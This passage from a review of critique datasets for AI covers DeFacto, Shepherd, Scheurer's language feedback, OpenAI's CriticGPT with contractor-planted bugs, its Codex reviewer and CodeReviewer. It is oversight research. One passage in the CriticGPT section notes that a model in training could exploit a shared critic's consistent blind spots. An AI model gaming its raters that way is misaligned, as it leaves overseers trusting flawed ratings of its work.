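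The explanations were more useful for a model that had to find and fix errors by itself. Liu and colleagues found that models trained to write an explanation before the revised summary did better on both factuality measures than models that wrote only the revision. For T0pp, DAE rose from 0.835 to 0.867. When T0pp wrote instructions first, DAE fell to 0.804. This may be because instructions specify what to change but not why, although for one of the other two models the difference was smaller, and it was reversed on DAE. *Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline* (2023) later reused the instructions to train a model that writes instructions for an editor on how to make a summary match a user's preferences, with factual consistency as the test case.

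### Errors that the annotators missed

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined much of DeFacto in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* and found many more mistakes. They wanted a benchmark that described every error separately, so they reviewed 1,650 of the summaries themselves. They estimate that 25% of the explanations for faulty summaries needed no changes, 48% only needed splitting because they combined several errors, and 27% needed harder repairs. For instance, one annotator wrote that a sports summary contained unsupported information, "e.g. BDO title, etc.", but did not mention that a player's nationality was also missing from the article.

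Peisakhovsky and colleagues then had a language model suggest further errors, which they accepted or rejected by hand, raising the total from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto lists as consistent, 128 contained an error, so a critic trained on those verdicts would learn to overlook flaws, as in the OpenAI project. If the same rate holds for the rest of the dataset, about 78% of the summaries were faulty, rather than the 71% the original annotators reported. The researchers discarded another 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, so even under a narrow definition some cases have no clear answer. Two of the researchers independently checked 150 examples, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73.

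Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tested four large models from 2024 on the corrected data, without fine-tuning. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67. The errors they missed most often were true details that the article didn't contain, such as the biscuit factory's location on the Wirral. When annotators replaced such details with similar but false ones, one model caught 88.1% of them, so its background knowledge had probably made the true versions look acceptable. The false alarms were often about facts that the summary had left out, although the models' instructions were to check only the claims in the summary.

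In their comparison of prompts, the models judged more accurately whether a summary had any error when they first tried to list the errors than when they answered yes or no directly. Saunders and colleagues had trained their critic to give the yes-or-no label before the critique. The two set-ups differ too much to settle which order is better, but it would be worth testing both orders on a trained critic.

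### Feedback collected to improve summaries

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected human feedback on summaries of Reddit posts for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, though not to train a critic. The training set has 5,000 examples. Annotators described each summary's most important shortcoming in any form they liked, compared two other summaries of the same post, and wrote an ideal one. The data collection and human evaluations together cost $40,000.

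Scheurer and colleagues gave the feedback to a language model, which produced five revisions of the summary and then chose the one that seemed to follow the feedback best. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to write that revision from the post alone, without the feedback, so it learned to write better summaries but not to criticise them. Its summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons, slightly more than the 28.9% for a version trained on the annotators' ideal summaries.

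The feedback influenced the revisions. They addressed the main complaint 49.6% of the time when the model could read the feedback and 30.8% when it had to improve the summary without it. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the figure to 57.4%. The model often failed to address the complaint even when it could read it, so a revision isn't always a reliable record of what the critique said.

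The feedback also depended on who wrote it. In the group's earlier, smaller study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the researchers wrote 100 pieces of feedback themselves, often stating what the new summary should include. Choosing the revision closest in meaning to the feedback worked well in that study, but it did no better than random choice on the paid annotators' feedback, which was more varied.

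### How Shepherd turned forum threads into critiques

DeFacto covers one kind of flaw in one kind of text. For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta wanted a critic that could handle many tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 critiques. They paid for 1,317 of these, so most of the other 6,700 or so must have come from online forums.

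The forum material came from Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites, and from 16 Reddit communities with serious discussions, such as r/AskHistorians and r/AskCulinary. Wang and colleagues treated each post as a question, the comments on it as answers and the replies to those comments as possible critiques. Many replies were jokes or follow-up questions, so they filtered them in several steps:

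1. They looked for phrases that suggest a verdict. "You're right" or "agree" pointed to a largely correct answer with a suggestion attached, and "wrong" or "beg to differ" pointed to an error. They also collected replies after which the user had edited the answer.
2. They used the readers' votes, counting upvotes minus downvotes. A reply that claimed an error had to score above 2 and higher than the answer it criticised. For replies that broadly agreed, they dropped cases in which the answer scored below 10 and the reply below 2.
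3. They kept only the highest-scoring critique per post, and removed offensive language, anything with links or images, and comments that questioned the original post instead of the answer.

Votes and key phrases are easy to collect, but they measure whether readers liked a reply, which is only loosely related to whether it was correct. In one published example, an answer said that Microsoft had no plans to support a web design feature in Internet Explorer 8 and had announced nothing beyond that version. The critique calls this "obviously wrong" because version 9 was supposed to support the feature, but the answer may well have been correct when it was posted. A model could learn from such an example to contradict an answer using information that appeared later.

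### The paid critiques

Wang and colleagues hired RWS Moravia for the paid part, which supplied expert annotators and quoted $8 per example. Most of the examples came from eight datasets that test reasoning and two that contain summaries, one of them DeFacto. Of the 1,317 examples, 431 were school mathematics problems, 246 were questions about everyday physical tasks, and only 55 came from the two summary datasets.

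Annotators saw the task, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and described any errors in the candidate. They sorted errors into six types: arithmetic, coherence and deduction, consistency with the context, veracity (made-up or irrelevant information), redundancy, and common sense. The guidelines showed how specific to be. In one practice problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the candidate answer claims 48/2 = 22. The critique "48/2=24" was too brief because it gave a correction without saying what was wrong. A good critique said that the first step contained a mistake and followed the correction through to the final answer.

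The error types were of limited use here too. "Coherence and deduction" was the most frequent type in all ten datasets, but it covers everything from a missing step to a poorly organised summary. Wang and colleagues dropped all comments about redundancy and consistency with the context because they found them unhelpful. They joined the remaining comments on each answer into a paragraph with words like "Firstly" and "Besides", so the model learned from the prose rather than the labels.

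Showing annotators the correct answer makes their work quicker and probably more accurate. It also creates a mismatch, because the critic must later judge answers without seeing the correct one. An annotator with the correct answer can see at once that 22 should be 24, but a small model that learns to write equally confident corrections may claim errors that it can't verify.

### How Shepherd performed

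Wang and colleagues compared Shepherd with three other models on 352 answers: Alpaca, a general assistant built on LLaMA-7B; SelFee, a critic of the same size trained on 178,000 examples that its developers obtained from ChatGPT; and ChatGPT itself (GPT-3.5 Turbo). The table shows how often judges preferred Shepherd's critique.

| Shepherd compared with | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
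| Alpaca | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| SelFee | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| ChatGPT | 56.0% | 49.6% |

The 72.4% is probably a misprint, as the results for the seven test sets average 75.1%. Either way, Shepherd was much better than Alpaca. Its lead over SelFee in GPT-4's judgments is barely larger than one standard error (about 2.7 points for 352 answers). Human judges saw a clearer difference between these two, and they rated Shepherd and ChatGPT about equal.

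The judges also graded each critique from 1 to 7, but these grades are harder to interpret. In the published human averages, ChatGPT scored higher than Shepherd, 4.59 to 4.41. But Shepherd has the higher grade on six of the seven test sets, and averaging the seven gives 4.55 for Shepherd and 4.31 for ChatGPT. The sets are nearly equal in size, so weighting them by size can't explain the reversal.

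GPT-4 graded Shepherd second to last, at 5.37, behind SelFee at 5.49 and ChatGPT at 6.25, even though it had preferred Shepherd to both in direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparisons are more trustworthy, and there are good reasons to distrust the grades. GPT-4 gave Alpaca an average of 4.69, which means mostly correct verdicts on their scale, whereas people gave it 2.91. GPT-4 also rewarded SelFee for generic advice, such as adding more examples to an answer that already had plenty. However, Wang and colleagues had also used GPT-4's judgments to choose the final version of Shepherd, which may have favoured it in the comparisons, so its tie with ChatGPT among human judges is the safer result.

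Shepherd's critiques varied more in quality than ChatGPT's. More of them scored 7 (a correct verdict with very useful suggestions), but more also scored 2 (a wrong verdict). In one published example, a model had answered that frogs eat insects and other small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. The reference answer mentioned only insects. Alpaca, SelFee and ChatGPT all approved the answer, while Shepherd marked it inaccurate. A judge who looked only at the verdict would count Shepherd's critique as a success, but it also stated that some frogs are herbivores that live mainly on plants, which is further from the truth than the answer it was correcting.

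Shepherd did best against ChatGPT with human judges on CritiqueEval, a set of 52 Reddit questions posted after both models' training data ended. The judges preferred Shepherd 66.3% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that it generalises to new material. But Shepherd had trained on thousands of forum critiques, some from Reddit, so its familiarity with the format could also explain the result.

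### Why paid critiques helped

Wang and colleagues concluded that the forum critiques were more informative and diverse than the paid ones, though also more informal. This makes sense, because someone who corrects a stranger on a forum for engineers or vets has usually chosen a subject they know, and can draw on experience that the answer's author lacks. The paid annotators worked on whatever problems they received and compared each answer with the correct one, so their critiques could add little to what was already in the task or the reference answer.

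Even so, adding paid critiques improved Shepherd. Wang and colleagues trained versions on all the forum data plus 100, 600 or 1,300 paid critiques, and GPT-4 rated their critiques on CritiqueEval more highly as the number of paid critiques grew. The test questions came from Reddit, while the paid critiques were mostly about mathematics, logic and common sense, so the gain can't be due to similar subject matter.

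One likely reason is that the paid critiques were more consistent. Each had passed a quality check and stated what was wrong and why, whereas a forum reply might be sarcastic, mistaken or only partly about the answer. A few hundred clear examples could teach a model what a critique should look like, while the forum data supplied the range of subjects. Another possibility is that the paid critiques mainly taught Shepherd to write in the style that the judge's instructions rewarded, with a clear verdict followed by a correction. The experiment doesn't show whether Shepherd got better at finding faults or at presenting them. It also doesn't compare the two sources at equal size, because every version included all the forum data.

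### Scoring the critiques claim by claim

Sun and colleagues took 100 human critiques from Shepherd's dataset, split them into claims, and scored them. They compared the human critiques with 200 critiques that various models wrote of the same answers.

GPT-4 assigned the earlier scores of 83% for precision and 61% for recall, using its own reference critiques. For a stricter check, two postgraduate students labelled every claim, and a third resolved their disagreements. The table shows the resulting scores, averaged over critiques.

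| Critiques written by | Claims per critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd's annotators | 3.3 | 85.4% | 51.0% | 58.2% |
| Language models | 8.1 | 71.1% | 54.4% | 58.2% |

The annotators' precision hardly differs from GPT-4's estimate, but their recall is about ten points lower. The models made more than twice as many claims as the annotators, but their recall was only three points higher and their precision was fourteen points lower. The two score equally well on F1. A developer who wants training data with few hallucinated flaws would prefer the human critiques, while one who wants wide coverage has little reason to prefer either.

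Counting claims can hide a critique's most important mistake, because a false verdict counts no more heavily than a false remark about style. One test question asked who is "an injured athlete in bed", given that Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick. The answer under review chose Kevin, although its own explanation said that Nick was injured. A critique by Vicuna-33B, an open model, declared the answer correct and asked for a clearer explanation. Despite the wrong verdict, five of the critique's seven claims were true, and it covered two of the five reference claims. Its precision is therefore 71%, its recall 40% and its F1 20/39, or about 0.51 (Sun and colleagues print 10/39, which doesn't follow from their formula).

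Claim-level scoring still seems better than asking GPT-4 for a single grade, as Wang and colleagues had done. For the models' critiques, GPT-4's claim-by-claim scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the students' F1 scores, compared with 0.39 for its single grades. The comparison somewhat favours the claim-based method, because the students used the same references and list of claims as that method.

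### What replaced these critics

The models in this section are now obsolete. By some measures, T0pp already generated worse editing instructions than GPT-4 in 2023, and Shepherd only matched GPT-3.5. Developers of open critics soon switched to using stronger models to write critiques in bulk, for far less than $8 per critique. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) compared its training data with three existing critique datasets, all written by GPT-4.

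How well these newer critics did depended on the test. In Sun and colleagues' ranking, which GPT-4 scored, Auto-J, an open critic with 13 billion parameters trained on GPT-4's critiques, came first with an F1 of 71%, followed by GPT-3.5 with 69% and Shepherd's annotators with 64%. But Auto-J had an obvious advantage because it had learned to imitate GPT-4, which also supplied the references. On the objective feedback score in *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark that tests critics in several ways, Auto-J had 36.1, well behind the general-purpose models GPT-3.5 (51.4) and GPT-4 (63.5).

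## CriticGPT and bugs inserted by contractors

Saunders and colleagues had suggested moving from summaries to tasks with more objective answers, such as programming, and two years later McAleese and colleagues did so at OpenAI. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that reviews Python code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to plant bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one. These human-written critiques served as a reference for ranking critiques written by models, and CriticGPT learned from the rankings through RLHF rather than by imitating the contractors.

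McAleese and colleagues also chose code for practical reasons. Buggy code can compromise the systems that run it, and OpenAI planned to have models do much of its AI safety research, which involves a lot of programming.

### How the contractors planted bugs

The code came from the data that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and kept only the largest block of code from each. For the tampered part of the dataset, a contractor then worked through four steps:

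1. They edited the code to insert a subtle bug, and sometimes more than one.
2. After inserting each bug, they wrote an explanation of it, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. They ran a critic model on the edited code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. They rated and ranked four critiques of the edited code. Models had written three, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the contractor's own explanations.

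One of the published examples shows a subtle bug, though ChatGPT introduced this one itself rather than a contractor. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir", which is also true of files in the folder "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and pointed out that similarly named folders would pass the test. A contractor could insert the same bug into code that correctly compares whole folder names, and would then explain it much as CriticGPT did.

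The check in step 3 is lenient. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, it misses at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes the check 87.5% of the time, and even one it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it still made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the research team. They twice replaced the critic that contractors tested against during the project. As a result, many of the bugs had got past ChatGPT, and many others had got past an early CriticGPT.

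Planted bugs could have a telltale sign, such as a change in coding style, that would let a model find them without understanding the program. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small classifiers struggled and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the bugs had no such sign, since the small classifiers could probably have learned to spot a superficial clue too.

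### Four reasons for tampering

McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not relying on rankings of critiques of ordinary, unedited code, although these would have been simpler to collect. First, style influences which critiques people prefer, so a model may look better than it is. Second, contractors may be unable to verify obscure claims in a critique. Third, they may not notice that a critique has left out an important problem. Finally, many answers have no serious flaw, so critiques of them are of little use for training a critic.

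Tampering deals well with omissions and with the shortage of flawed answers. The contractor knows of at least one real bug in the code, so they can see at once whether a critique mentions it. They don't have to find the bug themselves, which OpenAI's earlier labelers often failed to do. The code also stays close to what ChatGPT normally writes, unlike the programs in existing collections of bugs.

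Obscure claims are still hard to check. Suppose the planted bug is the faulty folder check, and a critique reports both that bug and an alleged conflict between two software libraries. The contractor's explanation confirms the first claim but doesn't help with the second. Such explanations make it easier to measure whether a critic finds a particular bug, but they hardly help in measuring how much it makes up.

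### The size of the dataset

OpenAI has not released the dataset, because it contains material used to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues don't give the number of critiques, but they list total and average lengths in tokens. The human critiques total 916,000 tokens and average 125.89, so there are about 7,300 of them. The same calculation gives the other counts in this table.

| | Tampered code | Unmodified code |
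|---|---|---|
| Questions with code | 7,290 | 5,710 |
| Model critiques | 21,900 | 23,100 |
| Human critiques | 7,280 | None |
| Average model critique, in tokens | 310 | 226 |
| Average human critique, in tokens | 126 | – |

The estimates fit the procedure, in which each tampered program has three model critiques and one human critique, and each unmodified program has four model critiques. The estimates fit less well with the statement that the "large majority" of the training data came from tampering, since tampered programs make up only about 56% of the total.

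By this estimate, the dataset has roughly half as many human critiques as OpenAI's collection for topic-based summaries and more than five times as many as the paid part of Shepherd's. Each human critique also yields more training data than an example for imitation would, because a ranking of four critiques contains up to six pairwise comparisons. The 7,300 human critiques therefore yield up to 44,000 comparisons, half of them between two model critiques.

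### What the contractors rated

McAleese and colleagues had contractors answer six questions about each critique, on a scale from 1 to 7, to separate the different ways a critique can be good. A critique that identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one that makes two correct but trivial points.

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
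| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

If a program had several planted bugs, contractors answered the question about known bugs separately for each. They also had to explain their ratings, and more experienced reviewers checked a sample of the work (14% for the median contractor). For the overall rating, contractors were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

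The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking, so the planted bug affected CriticGPT's training indirectly, by helping contractors judge which critiques were better. CriticGPT receives just the question and the code, so it had to learn to find bugs without a description of them.

Human writing may still have influenced CriticGPT's style. Contractors tended to rate their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive. Because the rankings included the gold critiques, the reward model may have learned to favour critiques that resembled them.

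### How much the training helped

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, and CriticGPT received less further training. McAleese and colleagues repeated the RLHF stage with models of several sizes, and at each size contractors clearly preferred the trained critic to ChatGPT prompted for a critique. Larger models also missed fewer bugs. By extending that trend, they estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match the trained critic. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind that CriticGPT had trained on.

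*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* gives better evidence about the critique data in another comparison, between CriticGPT and a model trained on ordinary ChatGPT data for about as long and with similar settings. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs, so its advantage came from the critique data rather than from extra training.

### Agreement with and without a known bug

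Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. To check for the planted bug, they only had to compare the critique with a written description of the bug. Whether a complaint is too minor to mention depends partly on what the program is for and how careful its author wants to be.

A known bug also seemed to help contractors agree on the harder question of which critique was better overall. McAleese and colleagues took pairs of critiques that two contractors had both rated and counted how often the contractors preferred the same one. The contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code, but agreed significantly more often when the code had been tampered with and came with a description of the bug. When a contractor rated two critiques equally, the researchers broke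 the tie at random, which pushes the measured agreement towards 50% wherever critiques are about equally good.

The description may not explain all of the improvement, because the two kinds of code also differed in other ways. In McAleese and colleagues' tests, planted bugs were more severe on average than natural bugs, and a critique that misses a severe bug is easier to recognise as the worse one. A cleaner test would have two groups rate critiques of the same tampered programs and show the descriptions to only one group.

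### Training without tampered code

To find out whether inserting bugs was worth the effort, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The result on natural bugs is more important because unmodified code contains the mistakes a model really makes, so one might have expected it to be better preparation for finding them. GPT-4 scored the critiques using the same questions the contractors had answered, and the difference was so large that the team didn't pay for human ratings.

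McAleese and colleagues suspect that lower agreement between contractors was the cause. If two contractors often prefer different critiques of the same code, many of the comparisons are close to noise, and a reward model trained on them will train the critic poorly. The evidence on agreement fits this explanation, but at least two others are possible. Unmodified programs often have no serious bug, so critics trained only on them had fewer bugs to learn from. Also, if the team left out the tampered programs without replacing them, the training set shrank by more than half.

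The experiment therefore shows the value of the whole procedure, but it doesn't separate the effect of the contractors' explanations from the effect of the bugs they inserted. Repeating it with the explanations hidden from raters would show how much the written critiques contributed.

### Human reviewers compared with models

Contractors also wrote critiques of code without knowing in advance what was wrong with it. These critiques were separate from the gold critiques and served as a human baseline for CriticGPT. The reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. They could decline tasks, but declined only 4%.

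Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and none rated their own. On programs with inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ChatGPT also both found more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. Contractors had chosen many of these bugs because a model could miss them, so the selection, if anything, favoured the human reviewers.

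The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier contractor had rated poorly, citing a clear problem. People had therefore already caught them all, but CriticGPT still won most of the comparisons.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
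| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide as a 69% interval. For CriticGPT against a human, the 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%, so the advantage is unlikely to be chance. Because the first two results are nearly identical, the figure of 63% is used for both. In the paper's abstract it is CriticGPT's win rate against people, and in OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), it is the win rate against ChatGPT.

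To summarise results from many such comparisons, McAleese and colleagues used Elo scores, the system that chess players use for rankings. If critics A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 241 points corresponds to an 80% preference, and a lead of about 91 points to 62.8%. Ties count as half a win and half a loss. If the table uses the same rule, a result of 63% could mean that 50% of raters preferred CriticGPT, 24% preferred the human and 26% saw no difference, rather than that 63% chose CriticGPT.

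McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people did worse than the models. They thought the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments. Contractors also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to find. The researchers acknowledge that better human reviewers surely exist, but the contractors were representative of those who trained ChatGPT, whose judgments OpenAI wanted to improve.

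Human critiques were better in one respect, as they contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than the models' critiques. CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't mentioned writing. In another published example, CriticGPT correctly objected that a program for encrypting text ignored a tag that would reveal tampering with the encrypted message. It also criticised the program for importing the pycryptodome library as "Crypto" rather than "Cryptodome". McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program is a hallucination, but they don't say which. It is probably the complaint about the name, since "Crypto" is the library's normal name and "Cryptodome" belongs to a separate version.

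Raters usually preferred CriticGPT's critiques despite these faults. They may have cared more about serious bugs than about false alarms, which would be reasonable, but the rating procedure may also have encouraged this preference. Raters had a description of the known bug, so they could quickly see when a critique missed it, but recognizing an invented bug took more work. A rater who didn't know the library's naming rules could easily have accepted the complaint about "Crypto".

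### People working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether people and CriticGPT did better together. Contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added new ones.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted critiques had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. So contractors removed some of CriticGPT's false claims but let others through. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

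According to OpenAI's announcement, people with CriticGPT outperform those without it 60% of the time. This is a modest improvement, since two equally good reviewers would each win 50% of the time. It is also no better than the 62.8% that CriticGPT achieved alone. The difference between the two figures could be chance, and they don't come from a direct comparison between CriticGPT alone and people using it. But the figures are not evidence that raters valued the contractor's contribution. The reason to include a person is the lower rate of false claims, which matters more if someone will act on the critique than if they are only grading it.

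CriticGPT was meant to help produce better training data for ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues didn't test directly whether it did. They would have had to train one model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help and another on ratings made without it, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, but they give a reason why it might not. If every contractor relies on the same critic, the errors it consistently misses become consistent errors in the ratings, and a model in training can learn to exploit these more easily than the scattered mistakes of many individuals.

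### Finding more bugs and inventing more

Models that hallucinated more bugs also found more real ones, the same trade-off between coverage and false claims seen in longer critiques. Part of the trade-off arises because raters reported on the form whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, not how many of its comments were fake. If each comment has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing a fake problem, and one with five has a 41% chance.

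Human reviewers made fewer comments than the models, so their critiques would have contained fewer hallucinations even if each comment had been no more accurate than a model's. Sun and colleagues checked critiques of other kinds of answers claim by claim, and their results suggest that people are also more accurate per claim. McAleese and colleagues' results don't show whether this is true for code.

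They did find a way to adjust the balance without retraining the critic. A procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search makes the model quote another passage to comment on even when it would have stopped, and uses the reward model to choose among the results:

1. The critic writes four versions of a critique, each of which has to begin by quoting some of the code.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
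3. The critic extends each of these two in four ways, again starting with a quotation, which gives eight new versions. The search again keeps the best two.
4. After two more rounds of extension, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 versions in total.
5. From all 28, the search picks the one with the highest value of r + λh, where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and λ is a number that the user sets.

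With a higher λ, the search selects critiques with more comments, even if their scores are somewhat lower. For example, it selects a critique with five quotations and a score of 0.8 over one with three quotations and a score of 1.2 only if λ is above 0.2. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quotations. The version they usually call CriticGPT averages four.

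Without the search, CriticGPT's critiques had much higher precision than ChatGPT's but could be less comprehensive on natural bugs, so RLHF hadn't simply trained it to produce long lists of complaints. The search made both models' critiques more comprehensive, but ChatGPT didn't reach high precision at any setting. No model-only critic, at any search setting, was as comprehensive as the teams of contractors and CriticGPT while making so few false claims.

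McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect separate ratings and train a separate model for each setting.

### Recognising tampered code and naming the bug

Saunders and colleagues had found a gap between models' ability to recognise flaws in summaries and their ability to explain them. The classifiers that McAleese and colleagues trained to recognise tampered code could be used to look for the same gap in code. But the classifiers' scores did not reliably predict whether a critic would find the bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time.

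In these cases the critics explained flaws that the classifier had missed, reversing the earlier pattern. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier doesn't elicit all of a model's knowledge, and left the question to future work. The cases were selected for the classifier's mistakes, so they don't show that critics are better than classifiers in general. A critic's task is also easier in one respect, because it can list several possible flaws and succeed if one is real, while a classifier has to give a single verdict and must also pass good code.

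### What replaced CriticGPT

The programs in these tests were short, each fitted in one file, and each bug could be pointed out in one place. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs that involve several parts of a program, as natural bugs often do. They also recognised that the bugs people plant differ from the mistakes models make, which limited how well the training carried over to natural bugs. They proposed training models to insert the bugs instead of contractors, since a model might produce more typical errors. Contractors then perhaps wouldn't need to describe the bugs either.

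When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to use similar models in collecting human ratings. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI later built into Codex, its programming assistant. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. The group says the earlier research shaped its methods, but that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code, which helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms.

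Trębacz and colleagues also have an answer to the question of how many false alarms to accept, at least for programmers who use the tool. A comment is worth showing if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost. Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it and F the harm done by a false alarm. The value of showing it is:

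pS − V − (1 − p)F

This is positive when p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 21% chance of being right (15/70). For a bug that would waste 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75% (15/20). If the problem would waste only 4 minutes, even a comment that is certainly right is a nitpick not worth showing, because checking it takes 5.

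Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in their deployed reviewer in exchange for precision, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They consider it acceptable to favor recall over precision when an automated check scores code during a model's training, since no person has to read the false alarms. CriticGPT fell between these two uses because its critiques were meant to improve training data, but contractors had to read them first.

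At OpenAI, programmers who use the newer reviewer change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is a rough measure of precision, because someone may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues used problems that an earlier reviewer model had found and people had confirmed. In the tampering procedure a person writes the reference critique, whereas here the model wrote it and a person only verified it. This is less work for the person, but the test includes only problems already identified, so it can't be used to check whether new problems the reviewer reports are real.

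## Code reviews and peer reviews reused as training data

Programmers and scientists routinely criticise each other's work, and much of that criticism is public. Collecting it costs far less per critique than hiring annotators, and the reviewers often know the subject well. But a code reviewer writes to get a change fixed or explained, and a conference reviewer writes to justify a recommendation, so neither has much reason to list every flaw or spell out what the author already knows.

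### How CodeReviewer pairs changes with comments

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a contributor proposes a change in a "pull request", and other programmers can comment on particular lines before the project accepts it. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022), which came mainly from Microsoft, used these exchanges to build a dataset and a model, both called CodeReviewer.

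The data come from projects that were among the 10,000 most popular in one of nine programming languages, allowed redistribution, and had at least 1,500 pull requests. The basic unit is a "diff hunk", a block of added and deleted lines with a few unchanged lines around it. Each of three tasks has its own dataset built from these hunks.

| Task | Training examples | What counts as the right answer |
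|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a change needs a comment | About 266,000 | "Yes" if a reviewer commented on it, otherwise "no" |
| Write the comment | About 118,000 | The earliest comment by someone other than the author |
| Revise the code | About 150,000 | The new version of the same lines in a later commit |

The dataset for writing comments has almost eight times as many critiques as OpenAI's collection for topic-based summaries. For an earlier stage of training, Li and colleagues also gathered 2.5 million code changes with comments and 4.3 million without. They put different projects in the training and test sets so that a model couldn't score well by memorising one project's habits.

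Each label depends on an assumption about how reviewers or authors behave. Treating uncommented code as correct has the same problem as OpenAI's "not critiqueable" label. The problem is probably worse here, because OpenAI knew that a labeler had read the summary, while a GitHub reviewer may have only skimmed the file. The revision task assumes that a later change to the same lines was a response to the comment, but the author may have changed them for another reason.

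CodeReviewer had 223 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Its comments scored 5.32 out of 100 on BLEU, compared with 4.83 for CodeT5, the general code model it was built on. Six programmers also rated both models' comments on 100 code changes, using a scale of 1 to 5. CodeReviewer averaged 3.60 for informativeness and 3.20 for relevance, compared with 3.03 and 2.40 for CodeT5. Li and colleagues hand-picked these examples for the quality of the code changes and human comments, so the ratings don't show how the model did on typical data.

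One of their examples shows how poorly BLEU scores can measure the quality of a review comment. A programmer had lowered the priority of a log message, and the reviewer objected that users would no longer see how their server was configured. CodeReviewer generated nearly the same objection, which scored 7.97. Codex, an early OpenAI code model, generated a comment calling the change a good example of how to use Docker, which scored higher, at 8.83.

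### A vague comment and an actionable one

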